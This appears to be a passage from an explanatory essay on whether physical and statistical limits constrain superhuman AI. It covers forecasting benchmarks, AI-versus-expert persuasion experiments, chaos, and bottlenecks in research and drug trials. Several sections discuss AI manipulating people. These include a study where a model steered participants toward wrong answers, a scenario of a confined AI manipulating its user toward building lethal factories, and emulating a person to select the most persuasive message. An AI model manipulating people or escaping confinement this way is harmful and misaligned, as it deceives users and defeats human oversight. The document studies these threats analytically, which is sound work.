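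### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting contests often use a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p, the Brier score is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose the true chance of the event is q. The expected score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

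A forecaster can remove the second term by setting p equal to q, but the first term remains. If the true chance is 0.7, the best expected score is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Someone who says 100 percent will get a perfect score 70 percent of the time but average 0.30. As with the coin on film, q depends on what the forecaster could know, so better information can lower the limit.

Nobody knows the true chance of a real election result, so this limit can't be calculated directly. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the average score over many questions into three measurable parts. Group the questions by the forecast they received. If nₖ of the N questions received the forecast pₖ, a share oₖ of those events happened, and ō is the share of all events that happened, then

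Brier score = Σ(nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ(nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The three parts are calibration error, resolution and uncertainty. For example, a forecaster says 80 percent on 50 questions and 20 percent on another 50, and the events happen 35 and 15 times, respectively. The calibration error is 0.01, because the forecasts are ten points too extreme. Resolution, which measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, is 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.25, so the score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22.

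The uncertainty term depends only on how often the events happened, so it doesn't measure irreducible uncertainty. A forecaster who knew every answer would have a resolution of 0.25 and a score of zero. A ceiling on forecasting would appear as a level of resolution that no forecaster could exceed. Calibration is easier to improve than resolution. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, reports that a simple statistical correction improved AI forecasters' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

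### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Half the questions come from data series, such as stock prices and records of armed conflict, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. For comparison, 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, answered one set of questions in July 2024. The organizers adjust scores for question difficulty because later AI systems answered different questions.

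| Date | Measure | Superforecasters | Best AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Brier score, all questions (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| April 2026 | Brier Index, market questions (higher is better) | 80.3 | 75.8 |
| August 2026 | Brier Index, market questions (higher is better) | 75.6 | 76.6 |

The October figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the April figures from Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), and the August figures from Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026), an independent analysis on a forecasting forum. On the Brier Index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50 percent scores 50. The superforecasters' index fell between April and August, although their forecasts were two years old, because the scale shifts with the difficulty of the whole question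 set.

A company called Cassi built the AI that passed the superforecasters. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model review their reasoning. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi's overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41). On market questions Cassi's lead is only about 0.005 on the Brier scale, far too small to rule out luck.

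Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but earlier experiments found that teams beat individuals. ForecastBench therefore has not tested the teams in Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI did no better than the market at forecasting American interest rates. Before a cut in September 2025, superforecasters put its probability at 100 percent, while the AI's forecast was below 90. For a single event that happened, forecasts of 100 and 90 percent differ by only 0.01 on the Brier score.

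A bigger problem is that forecasters could see the market price for each market question from ten days before the deadline. According to Dominus, ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without this price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day of the deadline and found that 442 were significantly worse. None was demonstrably better after he corrected for the number of tests, although Cassi and the superforecasters each were when tested on their own.

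Many of the questions were also easy. For half of the market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0 or 100. If an event has a 3 percent chance, a forecaster who says 5 percent will score, on average, only 0.0004 worse than one who says 3 percent. A much more skilled forecaster can therefore score only slightly better on such questions.

### Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs FutureEval contests in which ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answer some of the same questions as AI programs ("bots") at the same time. The bots cannot see the Pros' answers. Metaculus combines the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another, usually by taking the median. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the bot team gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the Pro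 team gave it. A score of −20 means that the Pros typically gave the actual outcome 1.22 times the bots' probability.

| Season | Bots' score against the Pros | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
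| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | About −7 to 6 |

The spring contest compared the teams on 99 questions (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). The Pros did better on 64 percent of them, but the bots often won by larger margins. The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the approximate interval follows from the p-value of 0.935 reported there. In the individual rankings, Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer. Both contests covered subjects such as business, sport and geopolitics.

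On 5 September 2026 an AI won Metaculus's seasonal Cup for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth, out of hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The Cup is weaker evidence than the contest against the Pros, since its entrants aren't necessarily the world's best and winning such a large field usually takes some luck. Still, AI has climbed the rankings quickly. One of Metaculus's own simple bots came 37th in the summer 2025 Cup.

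Prediction markets provide another test. The Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the AI forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. That is almost 16 doublings, which in Kelly's terms would require at least that many bits of information not reflected in the market's prices, unless much of the gain came from luck. Luck probably played a part, since this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

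### What the contests leave out

Some earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters relied on backtesting, which means testing a model on events that have already happened. The answers can leak in through its training data or through web pages edited after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.0934 on 177 old questions, compared with 0.0952 for a human crowd, but the result did not hold up on other questions. Telling a model to ignore the answers doesn't solve the problem. In another study, models that simulated not having the answers had very different Brier scores from models that actually lacked them.

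ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid leaked answers by asking about the future, but this favours questions that resolve within weeks or months. In 2015 Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Nobody has had time to test today's AI forecasters properly on questions that take years to resolve.

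Decision-makers often want to know what would happen under a particular policy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions, and experts thought it was still behind top superforecasters in November 2026. These questions are also harder to score because nobody sees what would have happened under the other policy.

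Human forecasters are improving too, with help from AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2023, raised forecasting accuracy by 24 to 28 percent. Such an assistant is more than a "simple automated tool", so a team using one would not fairly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

### Are the scores levelling off?

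AI forecasters' improvement did not slow as they approached the human level. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend to project that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. It reported probable parity in July 2026. Parity may have come early partly because the trend was based on basic models, while the July systems could search the web and combine several models. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass its Pros in mid-2027.

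The evidence since then is too noisy to show whether progress has stopped. The bots gained about one point against the Pros between spring and summer, which could easily be luck (p = 0.784). Metaculus would need about 20 times as many questions as it used in summer to reliably detect a real lead of two points.

AI forecasters still make mistakes that their developers could fix. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter article by a forecaster who works with Preseen, reports that these systems cannot read some web pages, are sometimes overconfident and occasionally misapply probability. Fixing these faults should improve their scores somewhat, though the gain may be negligible.

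### Persuasion by AI and by experts

AI has a clear lead over people in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI arguing for it, and rated it again. Nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table gives the results in percentage points.

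| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, they also had eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

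The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, the AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded more, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones.

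Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that human slowness is irrelevant to most tasks, but here it mattered. The debaters may have been close to the best anyone can do while typing at human speed, yet the AI did better. It did so without simulating anyone's brain, so any chaos in the brain was no obstacle. However, the experimenters prevented people from pasting in prepared text, and a team with a library of ready-made arguments might have narrowed the gap.

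In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The results apply only to strangers talking by text. A friend, or someone speaking face to face, might be more persuasive.

### Persuasion against self-interest

Changing your mind about a policy in a survey requires no sacrifice, so these three experiments don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction. The fourth came closer by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

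Donating to charity costs money, but people often want to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised this objection to an earlier test in which participants could give up a £20 bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that £1 is a low stake and that the results might differ with larger stakes.

In a 2025 experiment, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid participants for correct answers in a quiz while a person or a language model tried to steer them towards particular answers. The model was better than paid human persuaders at steering participants towards wrong answers, which lowered the participants' earnings. But the human persuaders were ordinary online workers, and the participants did not know they were being misled. Talking people into something they know will harm them may be much harder.

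### How to tell a ceiling from a lag

If forecasting had reached a ceiling, rather than AI just lagging, very different AI systems and strong human teams would reach the same resolution on new and genuinely uncertain questions, and stay there for years while AI improved at other tasks. Averaging their forecasts or giving them more time to think would no longer help. But they might also agree because they read the same news, or they may all lack the same information, as in the Fragile Families Challenge. The organizers would therefore also have to give some contestants better data and see whether their scores improved.

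To test persuasion, experimenters could offer participants a choice between £5 and £10, make sure they understood it, and have experts and AI argue for taking the £5. If increasingly capable models did no better than the experts, even with unlimited messages and several conversations, that would be evidence of a low limit on persuasion. The result would still apply only to small sums and to people who had agreed to take part in an experiment.

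## Arguments about how far these limits constrain superhuman intelligence

Contests can show that AI has overtaken people at a task, but not how far ahead it could eventually get. That has to be argued, and most of the arguments combine a limit from physics or mathematics with an assumption about which tasks it affects. Most people accept that the limits exist, but disagree about how high they are and whether a machine could reach its goals without running into them.

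### Would unpredictability stop intelligence from growing?

Some researchers fear a runaway, in which AI keeps improving itself until nobody can control it. Mauro Vallati, a computer scientist, describes in The Conversation an argument that physics would prevent this:

1. Solving problems requires planning, and planning requires predicting what will happen.
2. Beyond a certain level of detail, the universe is random and chaotic.
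3. A growing intelligence would therefore reach a point where its predictions could not improve.
4. Its intelligence would then stop growing, so there would be no runaway.

AI could not outsmart people by planning around extremely accurate long-range weather forecasts, because no such forecasts are possible. Vallati doesn't treat the argument as conclusive, since he thinks hidden variables might make the universe predictable.

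A machine whose predictions had stopped improving could still find better proofs, chip designs and chess moves. Chess, for example, has no randomness, so a player is limited only by how well they can calculate and judge positions.

The ceiling on prediction could also be far above the human level. Vallati does not estimate its height, which differs from task to task. For mid-latitude weather, better measurements might add about five days to useful forecasts. For computing speed, Lloyd's figures put the limit for a kilogram of ordinary matter at about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, at least 10²³ times what Carlsmith estimates is needed to match a brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, warns in his 2008 story *That Alien Message* against assuming that a limit must be a familiar size. He gives the example of a supernova, whose power is limited but still far more than a flame-retardant suit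 could withstand.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh is more cautious in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He sees no reason to think that people are close to the limits of intelligence, but also little reason to think the limits are far above us. He suggests that intelligence might have a limit like Dunbar's number, the 100 to 250 stable relationships that a person can supposedly maintain. Researchers inferred that number from the link between brain size and group size in primates, which implies that a larger brain could handle a larger group. Dunbar's number is therefore a poor model for a limit on every machine.

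### Can growth continue when resources run short?

A cap on computing power need not stop intelligence from growing, according to *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), which uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each improvement takes. If recalcitrance falls, the same effort improves the system faster.

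Improvements can also become harder to make. In The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, cites research by Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, which found that doubling a computer chip's density takes more than 18 times as many researchers today as it did in the early 1970s. Software has improved quickly, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen about threefold a year. But the number of AI researchers has grown too, so this doesn't show that improvements are getting easier.

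*Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, expects a shortage of physical resources to end any runaway AI progress. McGrew argues that researchers mostly wait for chips to run experiments on, so automating 99 percent of AI research would not make progress a hundred times faster, contrary to a popular argument. He estimates that researchers now get about 35 percent of the discoveries they could from those chips, and that full automation could raise this to 90 percent, a one-time gain of about 2.6 times. Going from 90 to 99 percent would add only another tenth.

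These are McGrew's own estimates, and they assume a fixed supply of chips. AI could help design better chips or find methods that need fewer experiments. Even if growth levels off as he predicts, the plateau could be well above the human level. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop near human intelligence, at least if many systems work together.

Machines could also greatly outperform people without predicting anything better than a human expert can. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective supply of computing, which includes gains from better software, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, enough to run more copies of each AI system running today than there are people. A reader replying to Heninger and Johnson on the forum LessWrong imagines 10 trillion AI workers, each as capable as an unusually smart and conscientious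 person and 100 times as fast. These workers could do far more research than humanity can, even though they could not predict a fair coin toss.

### Would chaos protect people from manipulation?

Heninger and Johnson make a narrower claim than Vallati's. They accept that AI could far surpass people at many tasks, but argue that chaos limits particular skills:

1. Manipulating a person precisely, or emulating a brain, requires predicting how that person or brain will respond.
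2. Parts of the brain can behave chaotically, which probably makes some responses unpredictable to any intelligence.
3. Manipulation and brain emulation are therefore harder than many people assume, even for an ideal reasoner.

AI Impacts gives the example of an AI, confined to a computer, that says something to make its user speak in a slightly different tone to the next person they meet. The change in tone sets off a chain of events that ends with factories capable of killing everyone. No reasoner could plan such a chain, because chaos would make some step unpredictable.

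A more realistic method would be to emulate one person, try thousands of messages on the copy and send the most effective one. This method won't work if emulation is impossible. Heninger and Johnson suspect the ceiling on manipulation is fairly low. They suggest looking at the most effective brainwashing people have achieved, though they had not yet done so.

Other replies on LessWrong point out that people already manipulate one another without emulating anyone's brain. AI has also out-persuaded experts without doing so. A fraudster doesn't need to know who will fall for a message. If it works on one person in a thousand and reaches a million people, about 1,000 will fall for it, give or take about 30, provided they respond independently.

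Controlling a particular person for years is harder. If chaos gradually erases a manipulator's influence, the manipulator has to keep renewing it. One reply suggests that a retreat into nature would then be enough to clear the person's mind. This could protect an official who can get away from the manipulator, but not someone who talks to the same AI every day.

### Does a mind need chaos?

The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on how much detail the emulation must include. AI Impacts lists estimates ranging from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations a second. A model of neurons and their connections might need 10¹² to 10¹⁷, while tracking the random motion of molecules would take about 10⁴³. By Lloyd's figures, that is roughly the most that a tonne of ordinary matter could perform.

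Even a small brain has proved difficult to simulate. Heninger and Johnson noted in 2023 that nobody had built a simulation that behaved like *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, although biologists had known the connections between its neurons since 1986. Lack of funding may be part of the reason.

Heninger and Johnson argue that anyone who believes in human-level AI mainly because brain emulation seems possible should be less confident. Some of the brain's abilities might even depend on chaotic amplification of quantum effects, which an ordinary computer might be unable to reproduce.

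A LessWrong reader answers that people can reliably do things like travel to the Moon, so their brains must have methods for finding regularities in the world. Programmers could write software that works on the same principles. If a brain benefits from chaos, random numbers should serve just as well. This seems right for a machine that only has to think as well as a person. But it does not help predict a particular person, because a copy with different random numbers will gradually diverge from the original.

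### Plans that do not depend on the prediction

Several replies to Heninger and Johnson argue that an intelligent machine would choose plans that work however the unpredictable details turn out. A good roof, for example, keeps out the rain whenever it comes, even though nobody can predict the weather a month ahead. Similarly, a skilled pinball player avoids the chaotic part of the table.

When no single choice works in every case, a planner can hedge. A farmer who doesn't know whether the season will be wet or dry can plant some crops suited to each and be fairly sure of a harvest. The farmer still makes less profit than one who could predict the weather.

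Sometimes a planner needs only an average. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that no system could predict exactly who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has reliable data on people's moment-to-moment feelings and circumstances. But statistics may show roughly when and where crime is likely, which is all a police chief needs to decide where to send patrols. The lack of data also isn't a law of nature, since constant surveillance could supply some of it, though it would severely invade people's privacy.

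Steering offers another way around unpredictability. One LessWrong reader objects that nobody can control a system further ahead than they can predict it. But a controller that keeps measuring has to predict only as far as its next correction. Some systems don't even need measurement. A pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot vibrates fast enough. With a light rod of length L, and a pivot that moves a small distance a to either side of its resting height, the condition is

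a²ω² > 2gL,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is 2π times the number of vibrations a second. A 10-centimetre pendulum with a pivot that moves a centimetre each way needs about 22 vibrations a second.

Steering usually stops working when the controller loses contact with the system. Other people may also be trying to steer the system, and someone who can observe and correct it every minute may be able to undo the work of a far more intelligent rival who can act only once a month. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that engineers can sometimes remove or control the chaos in a system, so not all chaotic systems are truly unpredictable.

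If chaos made all useful planning impossible, people couldn't plan either. To show that people are already near the limit of useful planning, someone would have to show that people have found most of the patterns worth finding and that the remaining chaos can't be avoided or controlled. Nobody has shown this for human affairs in general.

### A small lead over many decisions

Limits on prediction apply to both sides in a contest, so they don't stop the better reasoner from winning. Suppose A and B each make a series of yes-or-no forecasts. A is right 56 percent of the time, the best any reasoner could do, and B is right 54 percent of the time. In the table, their mistakes are independent and a tie counts as half a win.

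| Number of decisions | A's average lead in correct forecasts | Chance that A is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 51% |
| 100 | 2 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 99.8% |

A's lead is worth more if winnings can be reinvested. If both bet at even odds against other people and stake the fractions of their money that Kelly recommended, 12 percent for A and 8 percent for B, A's money typically doubles 10.4 times in 1,000 bets and B's 4.6 times. So if they start with equal amounts, A typically ends up with about 55 times as much.

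But if B had started with 100 times as much money as A, B would still be ahead. A would also have little advantage if everything depended on a single decision. In a game such as matching pennies, the weaker player can avoid losing on average by choosing at random.

Mukunda emphasizes resources. He cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that Los Alamos, the laboratory where physicists designed the first atomic bombs, accounted for only 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion. Plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. Mukunda concludes that an advantage in thinking cannot build an army or a power grid overnight. The figures show that thinking wasn't enough on its own, but not that it contributed only 4 percent of the result, since the plants would have had no bomb to supply without the physicists.

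A large enough gap in intelligence might matter more than resources. According to one reply to Heninger and Johnson, people have limited power over others partly because the people around them are about as intelligent as they are and can stop them. Someone surrounded by much less capable people could control them without predicting everything they did.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that the advantage of superhuman intelligence shrinks when goals are long-term, because everyone must then rely on rules of thumb. As evidence, they cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They concluded that people with specialized AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

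Heninger and Johnson doubt that conclusion. They agree that extra intelligence helps less in chaotic situations, but point out that finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult. Leaders may also need other qualities, such as charisma, which would explain the Swedish data just as well. The data describe the people who get these jobs, and are weak evidence of how well a much more intelligent machine would do them.

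### How much can a reasoner learn from a little data?

*That Alien Message* describes a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern that sends the Earth one bit a second, and the message stops after about a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits. Scientists study it for years and conclude that it may be a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. Later messages allow them to infer how the objects move.

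Yudkowsky's point is that people use very little of the information they receive. He claims that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. His argument has three steps:

1. One bit can be expected to remove at most half of the remaining probability, so 30 bits could be enough to pick one hypothesis out of a billion.
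2. Even a short video contains far more than 30 bits.
3. A good enough reasoner could therefore learn much more from it than people do.

A less efficient reasoner that removed a quarter of the possibilities with each bit would need about 72 bits to do the same job. Across a large subject, the more efficient reasoner could save years of experiments.

The weak point is that many of the bits in a video repeat one another or have nothing to do with the question. If two theories make the same prediction about an observation, it cannot help to choose between them. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, makes this exact:

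new odds = old odds × (probability of the data under theory 1 / probability under theory 2).

If two theories give an observation the same probability, that observation doesn't change the odds between them. Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by less than one part in a billion on how an apple falls, far too little for a webcam to detect.

titotal, a blogger who works as a computational physicist, argues that an ordinary video would not reveal even Newton's law that all masses attract each other. Two apples half a metre apart fall side by side without visibly moving together, which looks like evidence against the law. titotal calculates that their attraction would move them about the width of an atom in ten seconds. The correct figure is about ten times larger, just over a nanometre, but still much too small to see. A gentle breeze pushes on each apple several billion times harder. Henry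 Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in the 1790s only by building a delicate balance and shielding it from moving air.

titotal also published pictures of an apple and some grass with the post and later revealed that both were computer-generated. A reasoner that deduced the laws of gravity from them would have been wrong about the software that produced them.

Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses, perhaps not the leading one. An ideal reasoner could certainly invent the equations. titotal's objection applies to the stronger claim that such a reasoner would have good grounds to believe them. Intelligence can reduce the amount of data needed, but the data must still distinguish between the possible answers.

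### What intelligence must wait for

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists five things that could hold back even a machine smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

| Constraint | Amodei's example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them |
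| Intrinsic complexity | Powerful AI could predict a three-body system only slightly further ahead |
| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials |
| Physical laws | Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy |

Amodei expects these constraints to slow AI at first, but he thinks it would then find ways around many of them, such as new laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. He guesses that a larger number of talented researchers could speed up major discoveries in biology by at least ten times, partly because many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria, since the 1980s, but it took about 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He also thinks that most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so different teams could work on many at once.

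Mukunda is sceptical of Amodei's prediction that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He argues that intelligence is most useful where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding and mathematics, whereas cancer research needs experiments on living things that take years to respond. He also cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share p of a project becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

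1 / [(1 − p) + p/s].

If thinking takes up 60 percent of a project's time and becomes 100 times faster, the project goes only about 2.5 times faster. Making the thinking instant would hardly speed it up further.

Amodei could accept this calculation but deny that the other 40 percent must stay fixed. He imagines AI as a biologist who designs experiments and invents instruments, not as a tool for analyzing other people's data.

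### Can a five-year drug trial be shortened?

Suppose researchers want a drug that prevents heart attacks, and the project would take 11 years without powerful AI. The times in the table are illustrative.

| Step | Years | What could shorten it | What might still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a biological target and designing the drug | 3 | Better use of existing data, simulation | Making and testing the compounds |
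| Animal and early human tests | 2 | Laboratory-grown tissue, better choice of doses | Harms that develop slowly |
| Main trial | 5 | More participants, early signs of benefit | Benefits and harms that take years to appear |
| Official review | 1 | Faster analysis, new rules | Agreement about acceptable risks |

If AI made every step except the main trial ten times faster, the project would still take 5.6 years. Most further time savings would have to come from shortening the trial.

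Part of a trial's length comes from waiting for enough heart attacks to happen. For a trial with two equal groups, a standard formula gives the total number needed as about

42 / (ln r)²,

where r is the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it. This keeps the chance of missing a real effect to 10 percent and of finding a false one to 5 percent. If the drug cuts the yearly risk from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, r is 0.75 and the trial needs about 510 heart attacks. At those rates, researchers could observe 5,800 people for five years, 29,000 people for one year or 350,000 people for a month.

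Extra participants can therefore replace waiting, but only if the drug works at once. If the drug takes two years to protect the arteries, a one-month trial will miss the benefit however many people take part. The trial would also miss any harm that appears after three years. Giving an unproven drug to so many people would also be hard to justify.

Choosing experiments better could help researchers avoid some dead ends. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen and colleagues reported that people born with certain faults in the PCSK9 gene had lower blood cholesterol and fewer heart attacks. These inherited faults were in effect a lifelong trial of blocking the gene, and companies later developed drugs that did so. Existing medical and genetic records may contain many more such clues, and *That Alien Message* gives a reason to expect a better reasoner to find them.

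But early signs can mislead. Also in 2006, Pfizer stopped a large trial of torcetrapib, a drug that greatly raised "good" cholesterol, because more people were dying with it than without. The drug also raised blood pressure. A machine with a better model of the body might have foreseen the problem, but people would need evidence that its model was reliable before they skipped the trial.

A perfect simulation of the body would remove most of the wait for slow effects to appear, but nobody has one. Checking a simulation's predictions of these effects requires data on them, though records from old trials could supply some of it.

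Parallel trials can also replace successive ones. Suppose finding the right treatment takes four choices, each with three options, and researchers need a year of results to make each choice. Working in sequence takes four years and 12 trials. Testing every combination at once takes one year and 81 trials. A machine that could rule out one option for each choice in advance would reduce the 81 trials to 16.

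The drug trial supports Yudkowsky's argument that researchers could learn much more from existing records, and Amodei's argument that they need to wait for slow biological effects. Neither argument establishes a minimum time for the whole project, which depends on how quickly the drug acts and what evidence people will accept in place of a long trial.

### Curing ageing and restoring the climate

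Genewein and colleagues conclude that it is not easy to predict from the known limits whether a superintelligence could achieve particular feats, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a full human brain, or restoring the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity.

Thermodynamics doesn't rule out returning the air to its pre-industrial composition. The air now holds about 1.1 trillion tonnes more carbon dioxide than it did then. Separating a tonne from the air takes at least 0.44 billion joules, so removing the excess would take at least 5 × 10²⁰ joules, slightly less than the world uses in a year. Real equipment needs several times the minimum, and the oceans would release more carbon dioxide as the level in the air fell. The main problems would be the amount of energy, the machinery and the storage.

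Some species died out without leaving usable DNA or detailed records. If the information that distinguished them is now too scattered to recover, no amount of intelligence could bring them back, although a machine might be able to design something similar.

No known physical law prevents people from living much longer. The second law of thermodynamics allows a living body to repair itself as long as it takes in energy and gets rid of waste, and bowhead whales can live for about 200 years. This doesn't show that a treatment could greatly extend human life, since human bodies may fail in ways that are hard to repair. Biologists would have to find out which damage matters and whether they can reverse it safely. Even if a treatment let people live to 150, researchers would have to wait a century to see someone treated at 50 reach that age.
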